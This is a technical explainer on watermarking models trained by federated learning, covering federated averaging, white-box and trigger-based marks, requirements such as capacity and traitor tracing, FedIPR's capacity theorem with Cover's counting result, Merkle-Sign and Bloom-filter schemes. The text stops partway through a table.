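# Watermark requirements in federated learning: capacity, secrecy, efficiency and traitor tracing

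## What a watermark must do when many parties train one model

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate holders, called clients. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the resulting change to the model, called an update. A server combines the updates into a new common model and sends it out for the next round. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They worked at Google and were thinking of phones, which hold typed messages and photographs that are useful for training but that their owners have good reason to keep private. Hospitals and banks are now the other standard examples.

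A watermark is a hidden mark that a model's owners put into it so that they can recognise a copy later. Uchida, Nagai and colleagues proposed the first one for deep neural networks in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* (2017), borrowing the idea from images and video. They had in mind a single copyright holder who controls the training and marks the model before sharing it. In federated learning, by contrast, the model leaves the server long before training ends, every client must receive it to do any work, and a dozen parties may each have a fair claim to the result.

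### One round of training, and who holds a copy

Take a federation of $K$ clients, where client $k$ holds $n_k$ training examples. A round runs like this:

1. The server holds the current global model, a long list of numbers called weights; write it $w_t$. It picks a random fraction of the clients and sends $w_t$ to each of them.
2. Each chosen client trains $w_t$ on its own examples for a few passes and arrives at its own version, $w^k_{t+1}$.
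3. The client sends back that version, or its difference from $w_t$, which comes to the same thing for averaging.
4. The server takes a weighted mean, in which clients with more data count for more:

$$w_{t+1}=\frac{n_1\,w^1_{t+1}+n_2\,w^2_{t+1}+\dots+n_K\,w^K_{t+1}}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the total number of examples. When only some clients take part, the sum and $n$ cover only those clients. If a client with 100 examples returns 0.2 for some weight and a client with 300 examples returns 0.6, the new value is $0.25\times0.2+0.75\times0.6=0.5$. This rule is called federated averaging, and most of the watermarking literature assumes it.

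McMahan and colleagues found that averaging two digit-recognition models produced a bad model when the two had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same weights, the average did better on the full training set than either parent. Federated averaging benefits from this because each round begins from a shared model. A scheme that sends differently marked copies to different clients makes their starting weights slightly different, and *BlackCATT* (Rodríguez-Lois, Brau and colleagues, 2026) reports that for some architectures the updates then become incompatible.

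After step 1, every chosen client holds the full global model of that round. After step 2 it also holds a version tuned to its own data. Tekgul, Xia and colleagues (2020), in *WAFFLE*, who built the first watermark meant for federated learning, accept that the client's software may try to hide the weights. They assume that a determined client will get at them anyway, by reverse engineering the application or watching it run. Encryption could hide the weights during local training, but they count the delay, the bandwidth and the burden on honest clients against it. In their experiments the server draws 10 of 100 clients per round, so a hundred rounds put a thousand copies into other people's hands. Nor does a thief need the last one, since the model from the round before is about as accurate. (Marking only after training therefore comes too late, and later rounds wash out a mark that the owner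 wrote only at the start.)

Plain federated averaging creates two more problems for watermarks. All copies sent out in one round are identical, so nothing in a leaked copy identifies its recipient. Averaging also dilutes a mark that only one client writes. If ten clients hold equal amounts of data and one of them shifts a weight by 0.5 to write a mark, the shift shrinks to 0.05 in the new global model. In *Traceable Black-box Watermarks for Federated Learning*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe the same effect when the server writes the marks. If the server gives every client a distinct mark, the clients' next updates contain those marks, and a simple average fuses them.

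### Marks in the weights and marks in the answers

A white-box mark sits in the model's weights or internal values, and whoever wants to read it needs access to those. Lansari, Bellafqira and colleagues (2023), in *When Federated Learning Meets Watermarking*, a survey of nine schemes, write the embedding in a general form:

$$E = E_0 + \lambda E_{wat}, \qquad E_{wat} = d\big(\mathrm{Proj}(\mathrm{Ext}(M)),\, b\big)$$

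$E_0$ is the ordinary task loss, which training reduces to make the model more accurate. $\mathrm{Ext}$ selects some of the weights of the model $M$, and $\mathrm{Proj}$ turns them into a string; both steps depend on secret keys. The intended message is $b$, and $d$ measures how far the extracted string is from it. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets how strongly training favours matching the message, possibly at the expense of the task.

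In the version of Uchida and colleagues the key is a matrix with one row per bit. To read a bit, the owner multiplies each weight by the matching entry of the row and adds up the products. A sum of zero or more reads as 1, a negative sum as 0. Suppose the selected weights are $(0.4, -0.2, 0.1, 0.3)$ and the message has three bits:

| Row of the secret key | Sum | Bit |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, −1, 0) | 0.4 − 0.4 − 0.1 + 0 = −0.1 | 0 |
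| (−1, 1, 0, 3) | −0.4 − 0.2 + 0 + 0.9 = 0.3 | 1 |
| (0.5, −1, 2, −1) | 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.3 | 1 |

The model currently carries 011. If the owner wants 111, the first sum has to rise above zero. Raising the first weight from 0.4 to 0.6 changes the sums to 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, so all three bits are 1. Training makes such changes automatically once the penalty is part of the loss. The penalty must be smooth, because a hard cut at zero doesn't indicate which direction to move the weights. Uchida and colleagues therefore pass each sum through a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1) and use cross-entropy as the distance.

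The method has little effect on accuracy. Uchida and colleagues wrote 256 bits into one layer of an image classifier with $\lambda = 0.01$. With a random key matrix, the test error was 7.97%, against 8.04% without a watermark. It was 8.21% when each bit was stored in a single weight. Their explanation is that a large network has many settings of its weights that work about equally well, so training can usually find one that also encodes the message.

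The usual score for a white-box mark is its detection rate, the share of bits that come back right. Li, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *FedIPR*, define it for an $N$-bit message as

$$\eta = 1-\frac{1}{N}H(B,\tilde B)$$

where $H$ counts the positions at which the extracted string $\tilde B$ differs from the intended one, $B$. An unmarked model gets about half the bits right by luck, so 50% is the floor of this scale. In the example above, 011 against an intended 111 scores 67%, which with three bits proves nothing.

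A black-box mark sits in the model's answers, and the owner reads it by sending queries. Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, took it from backdooring, an attack in which somebody trains a model to give chosen wrong answers to chosen inputs. The owner picks a secret trigger set $T$, say abstract images with arbitrary labels, and trains the model on these along with the real data. To test a suspect model $M$, the owner submits the triggers and computes the accuracy:

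$$acc = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(x,y)\in T}\mathbf{1}[M(x)=y]$$

With 100 triggers and ten possible labels, an unrelated model should give the expected label for about ten triggers by chance. Tekgul and colleagues set the threshold for a match from the size of the trigger set and the number of classes. For models that generate text, *EmbTracker* (2026) counts a hit when the answer contains the preset output.

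A high score does not prove ownership on its own. A thief could search the stolen model for inputs that happen to produce odd outputs and present those as his triggers. Adi and colleagues therefore have the owner make a cryptographic commitment to the triggers, which hides them and prevents them from being changed later.

Which kind is better depends on what access the owner will get. Someone who sells a stolen model's answers through an online interface never shows the weights, so a white-box mark is useless until someone forces the thief to reveal them. Black-box marks avoid this problem, but they usually show only presence or absence, as Shao, Yang and colleagues (2022) note in *FedTracker*, whereas a white-box mark can spell out an identity. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues also consider black-box marks more disruptive to the main task because they change what the model does. A thief can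 also screen the queries used to check for a black-box mark. A trigger made of noise looks nothing like a customer's photograph, and Lansari and colleagues describe detectors that reject such inputs.

### Eight requirements, five of them refined

Uchida and colleagues listed five requirements in 2017: fidelity, robustness, capacity, security and efficiency. Lansari and colleagues list eight and state five of them more precisely for federated learning.

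| Requirement | For any model | Added for federated learning |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | The marked model performs as nearly as possible like an unmarked one | – |
| Capacity | The technique can embed multiple watermarks | Different clients' messages must not conflict, and there must be enough bits for them |
| Reliability | Few false negatives: rightful owners recognise their model with high certainty | – |
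| Integrity | Few false positives: honest parties with similar models escape accusation | – |
| Generality | The technique works whatever the model's architecture | It also works independently of added security and privacy mechanisms, such as robust aggregation or differential privacy |
| Efficiency | Embedding and verification cost little performance | The cost of embedding matters more, because clients may have little computing power |
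| Robustness | The mark resists attempts to remove it | The mark must show who redistributed the model: each actor has a unique mark in addition to the global one (traitor tracing) |
| Secrecy | The mark is secret and undetectable | Parties outside the marking cannot detect it; a marking client's updates resemble benign ones |

Li and colleagues, in FedIPR, illustrate the conflict in the capacity row with two hypothetical clients who write 010 and 101 into the same weights with the same key. One client needs the first sum below zero and the other needs it above zero, and no set of weights can do both. Separate secret keys reduce the conflict but don't remove it, because all the marks must still fit in the same weights. FedIPR includes a theorem on how many bits fit. *Merkle-Sign* (Li, Wang and Liew, 2021) defines capacity more roughly and empirically, as the largest number of marks that an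 owner can embed, all still readable, before the model's performance drops by a chosen amount.

For a single owner, generality concerns the network's architecture, but in a federation it concerns everything else that the server and clients do to the updates. Robust aggregation removes or limits outlying updates to stop sabotage. Differential privacy adds noise to updates so that they reveal less about individual records. Homomorphic encryption lets the server add up updates without reading them, which also prevents it from writing a watermark into the weights. Most of the nine schemes in the survey were not tested alongside such privacy tools, so there was little evidence that they met this requirement.

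A watermark must be efficient for clients, which may be phones. McMahan and colleagues expected phones to upload at 1 MB per second or less, and to volunteer only while charging on unmetered wi-fi, for a few rounds a day. Lansari and colleagues mention federations of up to ten billion devices, though the largest test among their nine schemes had 200 clients. Efficiency also matters for the server. In the Merkle-Sign experiments, embedding one mark in ResNet-50, a standard image network, took between 21 and 617 milliseconds, which is negligible beside a training pass of 44 seconds or more. But tracing requires a separate mark for every recipient, so at those speeds the server would spend between four seconds and two minutes of every round embedding marks for 200 recipients.

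Secrecy usually means hiding the mark from an analyst who inspects the finished model. In federated learning, a client may also need to hide the mark in its updates from the server. This is hard because a client's trigger set is technically a backdoor, and servers use robust aggregation to remove backdoors. A server that sees an outlying update cannot easily tell an ownership claim from an attack. In the scheme of Xu and colleagues, the server instead embeds the mark and tries to keep it secret from the clients.

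The survey puts traitor tracing under robustness, which is slightly odd. A mark that survives every attempt at removal still cannot identify who leaked a copy if all copies carry the same mark, and marks that differ between copies may be easy to remove. The grouping makes more sense for collusion, where several recipients merge their copies to blur the marks that distinguish them.

The requirements in the three rows without a refinement also change slightly. For integrity, the chance that an innocent model matches at least 18 bits of a 20-bit message is about 0.02%. If the verifier compares that model with the separate marks of 100 clients, the chance of at least one such match rises to about 2%, and the verifier would then accuse an innocent member of the federation. Tracing therefore needs longer messages or stricter thresholds than a plain ownership test. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues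 add fast convergence as a further requirement. The mark must be embedded by the time the model becomes useful, so that any intermediate copy worth stealing already carries it.

### Who writes the mark, and whom the others must trust

Lansari and colleagues sort schemes by who does the marking: the server, one or more clients, or the server and clients together.

Tekgul and colleagues assign watermarking to the server, the only party they trust. The model's owner shares the secret trigger set only with the server. In their threat model, clients may save a copy of the model at any round and try to remove the watermark, but they follow the training procedure because they want a good model themselves. Shao and colleagues make much the same assumptions, and *FedOT* (2026), on image generators, also assumes a trusted server and possibly malicious clients. This approach requires no extra work from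 clients. However, the server usually has no training data of its own, which limits the triggers it can use, and a client in a dispute with the server has no evidence of its own.

In FedIPR, each client instead generates its own message, key and trigger set, embeds the watermark during local training and later verifies it on its own. Li and colleagues treat the server as semi-honest, meaning it follows the procedure but may try to learn the clients' secrets, so clients still depend on it to average their updates properly. Shao and colleagues object that nobody can monitor what clients embed, so a harmful backdoor could come in along with the watermark. Xu and colleagues object that a malicious client can simply discard the mark it was supposed to write. This second objection matters less when the mark is meant to prove a client's contribution, because the client then wants to keep it. For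 tracing, the objection looks decisive, because a client that plans to leak the model has every reason to drop a mark that would identify it.

In Merkle-Sign, each client generates a key and submits it to the server. During training, the server writes its own mark into every copy it sends out, along with a surveillance key for that recipient which only the server knows. At the end it writes all the clients' keys and its own into the final model, so the model needs capacity for at least $K+1$ marks. The server also publishes a digest of the keys as a Merkle tree, a structure of nested hashes that lets anyone check one entry without seeing the others. Clients can use it to confirm that their key is on record. The server does all the embedding and the clients can only check it, so this joint marking still places more trust in the server. *Ten Challenging Problems in Federated Foundation Models*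 (2025) describes a similar division for large general-purpose models, where clients use marks to verify their contributions and the server uses them to detect unauthorised changes.

### Group ownership, contribution and leaks

Suppose three hospitals train a diagnostic model together, and a copy turns up at a company that none of them has dealt with.

The hospitals may want to prove that the model is theirs. Shao and colleagues call this ownership verification and treat the model as the property of the whole group. Their test should return "true" for any model derived from a client's copy, even after someone has tried to remove the watermark. The test doesn't need to identify the client, so one mark shared by every copy is enough.

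One hospital may want to prove that it took part, perhaps in a dispute with the other two. Li and colleagues call this property independency in Merkle-Sign. It means that client $k$'s own key passes verification on the published model with probability close to 1, and that the client can show this without its partners or the server. The mark has to belong to that hospital alone. It also has to be present in every copy, because all three hospitals share one final model.

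Or the group may want to know who leaked the model. Shao and colleagues define traceability as a function that takes the suspect model and the clients' individual marks and returns the number of the client the model came from. This requires each recipient's copy to carry a mark that no other copy has. Uchida and colleagues had already suggested such marks in 2017, for owners who want to track who has received a model.

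A mark that identifies a client as a contributor is not evidence that the client leaked the model. Under FedIPR, the company's copy would contain the marks of all three hospitals no matter which of them had leaked it, so finding the first hospital's mark there is evidence only that it helped to train the model. Nor does a tracing mark show that a client contributed, because a server that writes one into each outgoing copy will do so even for a client that has contributed only noise.

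FedIPR (Li et al.) uses the missing marks to detect such free-riders, clients who collect the model without doing any work. A mark that is present shows only that the client's updates entered the average, not whether they improved the model.

Merkle-Sign is designed to meet all three aims, but it does not meet them all once training ends. During training, each copy holds its recipient's surveillance key, so the server can trace a leak. The final model holds every client's key, so each client can prove that it contributed. But Lansari and colleagues point out that the scheme then has no procedure for identifying a traitor, because every copy of the finished model carries the same marks.

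## Capacity in FedIPR: every client writes its own bits

For every client to prove its part in the final model, the model has to hold all the clients' watermarks at once. Two 2021 papers studied how much a model can hold. In FedIPR, Li and colleagues let the clients write their own messages and worked out how many bits fit. In Merkle-Sign, Li and colleagues (a different team) had the server write the marks and counted how many it could add before the model became too inaccurate.

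### A message, a location and a matrix

Before training starts, each FedIPR client $k$ secretly chooses three parts of its white-box mark, namely a message $\mathbf{B}_k$ of $N$ bits, a location $\mathbf{S}_k$ that selects the weights to carry the message, and an embedding matrix $\mathbf{E}_k$ with one column per bit. As in the scheme of Uchida and colleagues, the matrix is the key, and each column defines a weighted sum of the selected weights whose sign gives the bit.

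The selected weights are the scale parameters of normalisation layers. Such a layer brings each channel (a feature map computed by the network) to a standard range, multiplies it by a learned scale $\gamma_i$ and adds a learned offset. Each channel has only one scale, so there are few of them. In AlexNet, an image classifier, the three layers that carry marks have 384 + 256 + 256 = 896 scales, compared with about 2.1 million convolution weights.

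Li and colleagues accept this scarcity because marks in the scales last. They trained a marked AlexNet for 50 more epochs without the marking penalty, as a thief might. The marks in the scales kept a detection rate of 100%, while marks in the convolution weights lost many of their bits. The same difference appeared after pruning, which removes weights that seem redundant. Much of FedIPR's capacity problem therefore comes from putting the marks in a small but durable set of parameters.

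During local training the client minimises a sum of three losses:

$$L_k = L_{D_k} + \alpha_k L_{\mathbf{T}_k} + \beta_k L_{\mathbf{B}_k,\theta_k}$$

$L_{D_k}$ is the ordinary loss on the client's own data, $L_{\mathbf{T}_k}$ teaches the model the client's trigger set, and the last term writes the message, with $\theta_k$ standing for the location and the matrix together. A client that doesn't want a mark sets the coefficients to zero. The last term is a hinge-type loss:

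$$L_{\mathbf{B}_k,\theta_k}=\sum_{j=1}^{N}\max(\mu-b_j t_j,\,0)$$

Here $t_j$ is +1 if the intended bit is 1 and −1 if it is 0, $b_j$ is the sum that the key currently gives, and $\mu$ is a safety margin. With $\mu=0.5$ and an intended bit of 1, a sum of −0.1 gives a penalty of 0.6, a sum of 0.3 gives a penalty of 0.2, and a sum of 0.5 or more gives no penalty. Once every bit reaches the margin, the penalty is zero, and only the real task and the triggers still change the scales. The server averages the updates as usual and does nothing extra for the watermarks.

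### Opposite signs from the same weight

Suppose two clients choose the same single scale $\gamma$ and both have the number 1 as their key. Client A wants to read a 1, which requires $\gamma>0$, and client B wants to read a 0, which requires $\gamma<0$. The scale starts the round at 0.2. A's training raises it to 0.3, B's lowers it to 0.1, and the server's average is 0.2 again. The two penalties add up to $(\mu-\gamma)+(\mu+\gamma)=2\mu$ for any $\gamma$ between $-\mu$ and $\mu$, so more rounds won't help. At most one of the two clients will read its bit correctly.

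A second scale and separate keys remove this conflict. Suppose A's key is (1, 1), which requires $\gamma_1+\gamma_2>0$, and B's key is (1, −1), which requires $\gamma_1-\gamma_2<0$. The scales (0.1, 0.3) give 0.4 and −0.2, which satisfies both requirements.

Now client C joins with the key (0, 1) and wants a 0, which requires $\gamma_2<0$. Subtracting B's sum from A's gives $2\gamma_2$, which must be positive for A and B to read their bits. So C cannot have its 0, although no two of the three clients conflict. If C wanted a 1, A's and B's bits would already guarantee it. Whether messages conflict depends on the bits as well as the keys, so clients who keep both secret cannot check in advance. Six of the eight possible combinations of three bits fit into these two scales.

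### Theorem 1 and its proof

In general each bit of each client is one such sign constraint on the shared scales $\mathbf{W}$:

$$t_{kj}\,(\mathbf{W}\mathbf{E}_k)_j>0$$

With $K$ clients and $N$ bits each, there are $KN$ constraints on $M$ unknowns, where $M$ is the number of scales. Theorem 1 of FedIPR concerns "$K$ different watermarks ($N$ bit-length each)" in "$M$ channels of the global model parameters" and has two cases:

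- **Case 1.** If $KN\leq M$, "then there exists $\mathbf{W}$ such that" $\eta_F=1$.
- **Case 2.** If $KN>M$, "then, there exists $\mathbf{W}$ such that"

$$\eta_F\geq\frac{KN+M}{2KN}$$

$\eta_F$ is the detection rate of the white-box marks. A footnote requires the embedding matrix to be "column (line) non-singular". The appendix states this condition more exactly, using a matrix $\mathbf{U}$ with $M$ rows and $KN$ columns that is formed by placing all the clients' matrices side by side. $\mathbf{U}$ must have full rank, which is $KN$ in Case 1 and $M$ in Case 2. Keys made of random real numbers satisfy this with probability one.

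For Case 1, Li and colleagues use Gordan's theorem. Each constraint becomes a column of the matrix, with its sign flipped if the bit is 0. By the theorem, the strict inequalities have no solution only if some combination of these columns, with no negative coefficients and at least one positive one, adds up to zero. For the three clients above, A's column (1, 1), B's (−1, 1) and twice C's (0, −1) add up to (0, 0). Independent columns have no such combination, so a solution exists. The result also follows more directly, because when the columns are independent, the equations $\mathbf{W}\mathbf{E}_k=\mathbf{B}_k$, with bits written as ±1, have an exact solution for any messages.

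The proof of Case 2 picks $M$ independent constraints and satisfies all of them. It treats each of the other $KN-M$ as satisfied with probability $\tfrac12$. The expected number of correct bits is therefore $M+\tfrac12(KN-M)=\tfrac12(KN+M)$, and dividing by $KN$ gives the bound.

"Half the time" is an average, and the main text words this too strongly. With one scale and two clients who want opposite signs, the formula gives $(2+1)/4=75\%$, but no value of $\gamma$ gets more than 50% of the bits right. If the two bits are random, they agree half the time and both come out right; otherwise only one does. The average is exactly 75%. The appendix defines $\eta_F$ as an expectation over keys and messages, and Case 2 holds in that sense. An unlucky federation can fall below the formula's value, and so can a single client in an average federation.

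### An example with 512 scales

Take $M=512$, the number of channels in one layer of the last block of ResNet-18 (another image classifier), and messages of $N=40$ bits.

Ten clients with 40 bits each need 400 bits in total. This is Case 1, in which some setting of the scales carries every bit of every message. Two more clients would still fit, since $12\times40=480$.

Twenty clients need 800 bits, and the bound becomes

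$$\eta_F\geq\frac{800+512}{2\times800}=0.82$$

This is 656 of the 800 bits, or about 33 of each client's 40. An unrelated model matches 33 or more of 40 bits about once in 47,000 tries, so a client with an average share of the errors still has good evidence.

Longer messages don't strengthen the evidence beyond this point. In Case 2 the bound gives each client $N/2+M/(2K)$ correct bits on average, while an innocent model gets about $N/2$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{N}/2$. As $N$ grows, the client's surplus over chance stays the same but the standard deviation increases, so the evidence is strongest at $N=M/K$. For ten clients and AlexNet's 896 scales, Li and colleagues put this optimum at 90 bits. They also find that any length from 18 to 550 bits keeps the chance of a false match below 0.0001.

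### Cover's count

Mathematicians had studied the same inequalities decades earlier in another setting. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, asked how many random patterns a simple classifier can divide into two arbitrary classes. The classifier computes a weighted sum and outputs its sign. Replace his patterns with the columns of the clients' keys, and his classes with their bits, and his question becomes whether random messages fit into $M$ scales. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof of the version that Cover published a year later. With $p=KN$ bits in total, the number of bit strings that fit is

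$$C(p,M)=2\sum_{i=0}^{M-1}\binom{p-1}{i}$$

The proof adds one bit at a time. Every string that already fits can take at least one value of the new bit. It can take both if some setting of the scales that encodes the string also makes the new sum exactly zero, because a tiny nudge then tips the sum either way. Holding one sum at zero uses up one of the $M$ dimensions, so the number of such strings is $C(p,M-1)$, and

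$$C(p+1,M)=C(p,M)+C(p,M-1)$$

For three bits in two scales, this gives $4+2=6$ out of eight, as in the example of A, B and C. The count requires every set of $M$ columns to be independent, which random keys again satisfy.

Dividing by $2^p$ gives the probability that random messages all fit without error. This probability is exactly one half when $KN=2M$, and for large $M$ it drops steeply around that point. In the example with 512 scales and 40-bit messages, it is 98% for 24 clients, 78% for 25, 31% for 26 and close to zero for 30.

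So for the twenty clients above, Theorem 1 gives an average of 82%, while by Cover's count a perfect solution almost certainly exists. The theorem is so cautious because its proof takes any weights that satisfy the first $M$ constraints and leaves the rest to luck, when it could search among those weights for the ones that suit the others too. Li and colleagues don't use Cover's result. It roughly doubles the theoretical room, provided that messages and keys are random. (Case 1 needs no such assumption about the messages.)

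### Why training may miss weights that exist

Both results concern what is possible when $\mathbf{W}$ can take any value. FedIPR's appendix notes that the analysis ignores the main task, which may confine the scales to a small part of the space. In training, the scales must also work for the classifier, and Li and colleagues say this compromise is why detection rates sometimes fall slightly below 100%, even in Case 1.

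Summed over all clients, the hinge loss is a convex function of the scales, so descent on it alone would not get stuck in a false minimum. Near the capacity limit, though, the constraints leave only a narrow cone of solutions. Inside it, every sum is small unless the scales are large, so clearing the margin $\mu$ takes large scales, and those change what the network computes.

Federated training adds another difficulty because no client sees the total. Each client runs gradient descent on its own $N$ constraints for two passes over its data, possibly at the expense of other clients' bits, before the server averages the results.

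### What the experiments found

Li and colleagues tested FedIPR on four tasks. AlexNet classified the small photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten classes, and ResNet-18, with 2,048 scales in its last block, classified those of CIFAR-100 into a hundred. DistilBERT, a compact language model with 2,304 usable scales, handled two text tasks, SST-2 and QNLI. Federations of 5, 10 and 20 clients embedded messages of different lengths. The detection rate was practically 100% as long as $KN$ stayed below $M$, and fell to about 80% when $KN$ exceeded $M$. In a comparison with five clients, the rate was still above the bound after this drop.

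The most detailed figures come from a harder test in which ten clients held different mixtures of classes. The table shows them alongside the two theoretical results. The measured column gives the range of results across two levels of difference between the clients' data.

| Model | Bits per client | $KN/M$ | Theorem 1, average | Chance of a perfect fit by Cover's count | Measured detection rate |
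|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 50 | 0.56 | 100% | 100% | 99.8–100% |
| AlexNet | 100 | 1.12 | 94.8% | nearly 100% | 99.6–99.8% |
| AlexNet | 150 | 1.67 | 79.9% | nearly 100% | 93.5–94.2% |
| AlexNet | 200 | 2.23 | 72.4% | nearly 0 | 86.9–87.1% |
| AlexNet | 300 | 3.35 | 64.9% | nearly 0 | 75.4–77.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 200 | 0.98 | 100% | 100% | 99.6–99.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 300 | 1.46 | 84.1% | nearly 100% | 97.7–99.0% |
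| ResNet-18 | 400 | 1.95 | 75.6% | 94% | 80.9–81.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 500 | 2.44 | 70.5% | nearly 0 | 78.0–78.5% |

Training did better than the theorem's average in every Case 2 row, but it also failed to find solutions that almost certainly exist. AlexNet should have room for all the bits at 150 per client, yet about 6% were wrong. ResNet-18 got almost all the bits right at $1.5M$, but nearly a fifth were wrong just below $2M$. This comparison may somewhat overstate the theoretical capacity, because FedIPR computes the penalty layer by layer. If each bit belongs to one layer, the limit applies to each layer separately, and the smaller layers fill up first.

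A low detection rate can still be strong evidence when the message is long. The lowest detection rates in the main experiments were between 71% and 76%, with 400 bits per client on the image tasks and 1,000 on the text tasks. An unrelated model matches 71% of 400 bits with probability about $10^{-17}$.

The trigger sets showed no comparable limit. Each client made its triggers by altering images slightly until a small network misclassified them. With up to 20 clients and 300 triggers each, the model gave the intended answer to at least 97.5% of them. Li and colleagues attribute this to the spare capacity of large networks but have no theorem for it.

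They put the cost in accuracy at no more than 2%, in federations of 10 to 100 clients. Their figures for 20 clients go slightly higher:

| Task | No marks | 100 triggers per client | 50 bits per client | 100 bits per client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 91.72% | 91.53% | 90.89% | 90.62% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 76.52% | 76.32% | 75.12% | 74.29% |

The white-box messages lower accuracy by up to 2.2 percentage points, while the triggers barely affect it. This is consistent with the explanation that the sign constraints prevent the scales from taking some of the values they would otherwise reach when trained on the task.

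The same marks helped expose free-riders, clients that do no training. Li and colleagues added two of them to a federation of 20 clients. One resubmitted old models and the other added noise to the current one. Within 30 rounds, detection rates were near 100% for the honest clients whose marks were tracked, while the free-riders stayed around 50%, the level expected from guessing.

Li and colleagues estimate that each client needs more than 40 bits for a confident claim. At 40 bits, Case 1 has room for 22 clients in AlexNet, 51 in ResNet-18 and 57 in DistilBERT. Ten thousand clients would need 400,000 scales. Li and colleagues leave this problem to future work, noting that larger federations tend to train larger models. In *FLClear*, Gu, Sun and colleagues (2025) count FedIPR among the schemes that reduce conflicts but limit the number of clients. They point out that triggers can also conflict,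 when two clients pick similar patterns and assign them different labels. FedMark, one of the later attempts to make more room, uses Bloom filters, according to *Robust Client-Server Watermarking for Split Federated Learning* (2025).

### When few clients take part in a round

In practice the server picks only a fraction $c$ of the clients each round, and a client that isn't picked cannot refresh its watermark. Li and colleagues varied $c$ in a federation of ten clients with 80 bits and 80 triggers each. Accuracy and both detection rates stayed constant above $c=0.2$. In the worst cases, the detection rate for white-box watermarks was still 97.5% on CIFAR-10 and 96.25% on CIFAR-100, but the rate for triggers fell to 68.75% and 62.5%. These worst cases presumably come from runs with $c$ at 0.2 or below, in which at most two clients train per round.

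The likely reason is forgetting. At $c=0.2$, a client trains in one round out of five on average. In the other four, other clients train on ordinary photographs that look much like its triggers but carry the correct labels, which moves the model's answers back toward those labels. Their training interferes less directly with the sign pattern in the scales, since their constraints use different keys.

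Even 62.5% is far above the 1% expected from guessing among a hundred classes, so the triggers remained usable as evidence. Robust aggregation weakens them to a similar degree. But ten clients make a very small federation. Tekgul and colleagues selected a tenth of their clients each round, and a phone in a federation of thousands might take part only a few times, so it would have little chance to write a black-box mark and even less to maintain it.

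### Merkle-Sign: counting keys until accuracy drops

Theorem 1 takes no account of accuracy. The definition in Merkle-Sign is built around it. Li and colleagues start from a clean model and let the server embed one key after another:

$$M_1=\mathrm{Embed}(M_{\text{clean}},key_1),\quad M_2=\mathrm{Embed}(M_1,key_2),\quad\ldots$$

The capacity $\mathrm{cap}^{\delta}_{WM}$ of a model, for a marking scheme $WM$ and a tolerated loss $\delta$, is the largest $q$ for which all $q$ keys still verify and the performance $\mathcal{E}$ satisfies

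$$\mathcal{E}(M_q)\geq\mathcal{E}(M_{\text{clean}})-\delta$$

Merkle-Sign requires this number to be at least $K+1$. Li and colleagues think a formula for arbitrary schemes is hard to derive, so they measure the capacity by embedding keys until the model fails the test.

They tested this with five schemes. Two are white-box. A simplified version of Uchida's method overwrites 20 weights with chosen numbers, and MTL-Sign trains a small extra classifier on the model's internal values to recognise secret QR codes. The other three use triggers. One makes them from random patterns, Wonder Filter from stamps with extreme pixel values, and ATGF from images that a generator produces from the client's key. They stopped when the error rate had doubled, or at 10,000 keys.

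| Model and task | Accuracy, clean → limit | Uchida's | MTL-Sign | Wonder Filter | Random triggers | ATGF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow network, CIFAR-10 | 61.5% → 22.9% | 8 | 90 | 33 | 7 | 7 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 89.1% → 78.2% | ≥10,000 | ≥10,000 | 663 | 572 | 582 |
| ResNet-50, MNIST | 99.7% → 99.4% | ≥10,000 | ≥10,000 | 494 | 411 | 417 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 67.7% → 35.4% | ≥10,000 | ≥10,000 | 779 | 712 | 710 |

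Larger networks hold more triggers. A shallow network has room for seven clients' random triggers, and ResNet-18 has room for several hundred. Comparisons between tasks mean less, because the limit is a doubled error rate and the accuracy lost by doubling it varies widely from task to task. ResNet-50 seems to hold more triggers on CIFAR-100 than on the handwritten digits of MNIST, but on CIFAR-100 it can lose almost half its accuracy before reaching the limit, which would leave it too inaccurate to sell. A fixed limit of one or two percentage points of lost accuracy would have given more useful numbers.

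In these experiments the triggers do more harm than the white-box marks, whereas in FedIPR the white-box marks did more. The placement of the marks probably explains much of the difference. Overwriting 20 weights among millions hardly disturbs a network, while FedIPR constrains nearly all of the few scales in a layer. FedIPR's triggers are also close to ordinary photographs, and the clients train on them together with real data. The server in Merkle-Sign has no training data and adds its triggers key by key. Neither paper's numbers therefore apply to the other's scheme.

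Li and colleagues stress that having enough capacity does not ensure that training goes well. ResNet-50 converged more slowly as the number of clients grew from 50 to 100 to 200. With the trigger-based schemes, convergence was at risk once the number of clients approached the capacity. Final accuracy dropped by at most 3.1%.

Both definitions also assume that only the rightful owners write watermarks into the model. A thief can add his own marks and may overwrite theirs in the process. *Revisiting the Information Capacity of Neural Network Watermarks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) redefines capacity, by analogy with a noisy communication channel, as the amount of identity information that an owner can still verify. It also estimates an upper bound on this capacity under deliberate overwriting. If an owner's message exceeds the capacity, the paper proposes conveying it through several rounds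 of verification.

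## Other ways to mark a model for many owners

FedIPR and Merkle-Sign give every client a separate mark in the same model, so each new client uses up some of the model's watermark capacity. Later schemes encode the marks differently, choose keys that are unlikely to be similar, or embed a single mark for the whole federation. A single mark takes the same capacity however many clients there are, but someone has to safeguard its key.

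### FedMark and Bloom filters

*Robust Client-Server Watermarking for Split Federated Learning* reports that Zhang, Tang and colleagues evaluated the capacity limits of earlier schemes, then built FedMark (2024) on Bloom filters.

A Bloom filter is a compact record of which names belong to a set. *Towards Collaborative Anti-Money Laundering Among Financial Institutions* (2025) describes the standard form, which has an array of positions that all start at 0 and several hash functions that each map a name to one position. Adding a name sets its positions to 1. When a name is checked, it is definitely not in the set if any of its positions is 0. If they are all 1, the name is probably in the set, but other names may have set those positions.

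Take ten positions, numbered 0 to 9, and two hash functions. After clients A and B have joined, the array reads 0010100100.

| Name | Its two positions | Values there | Result |
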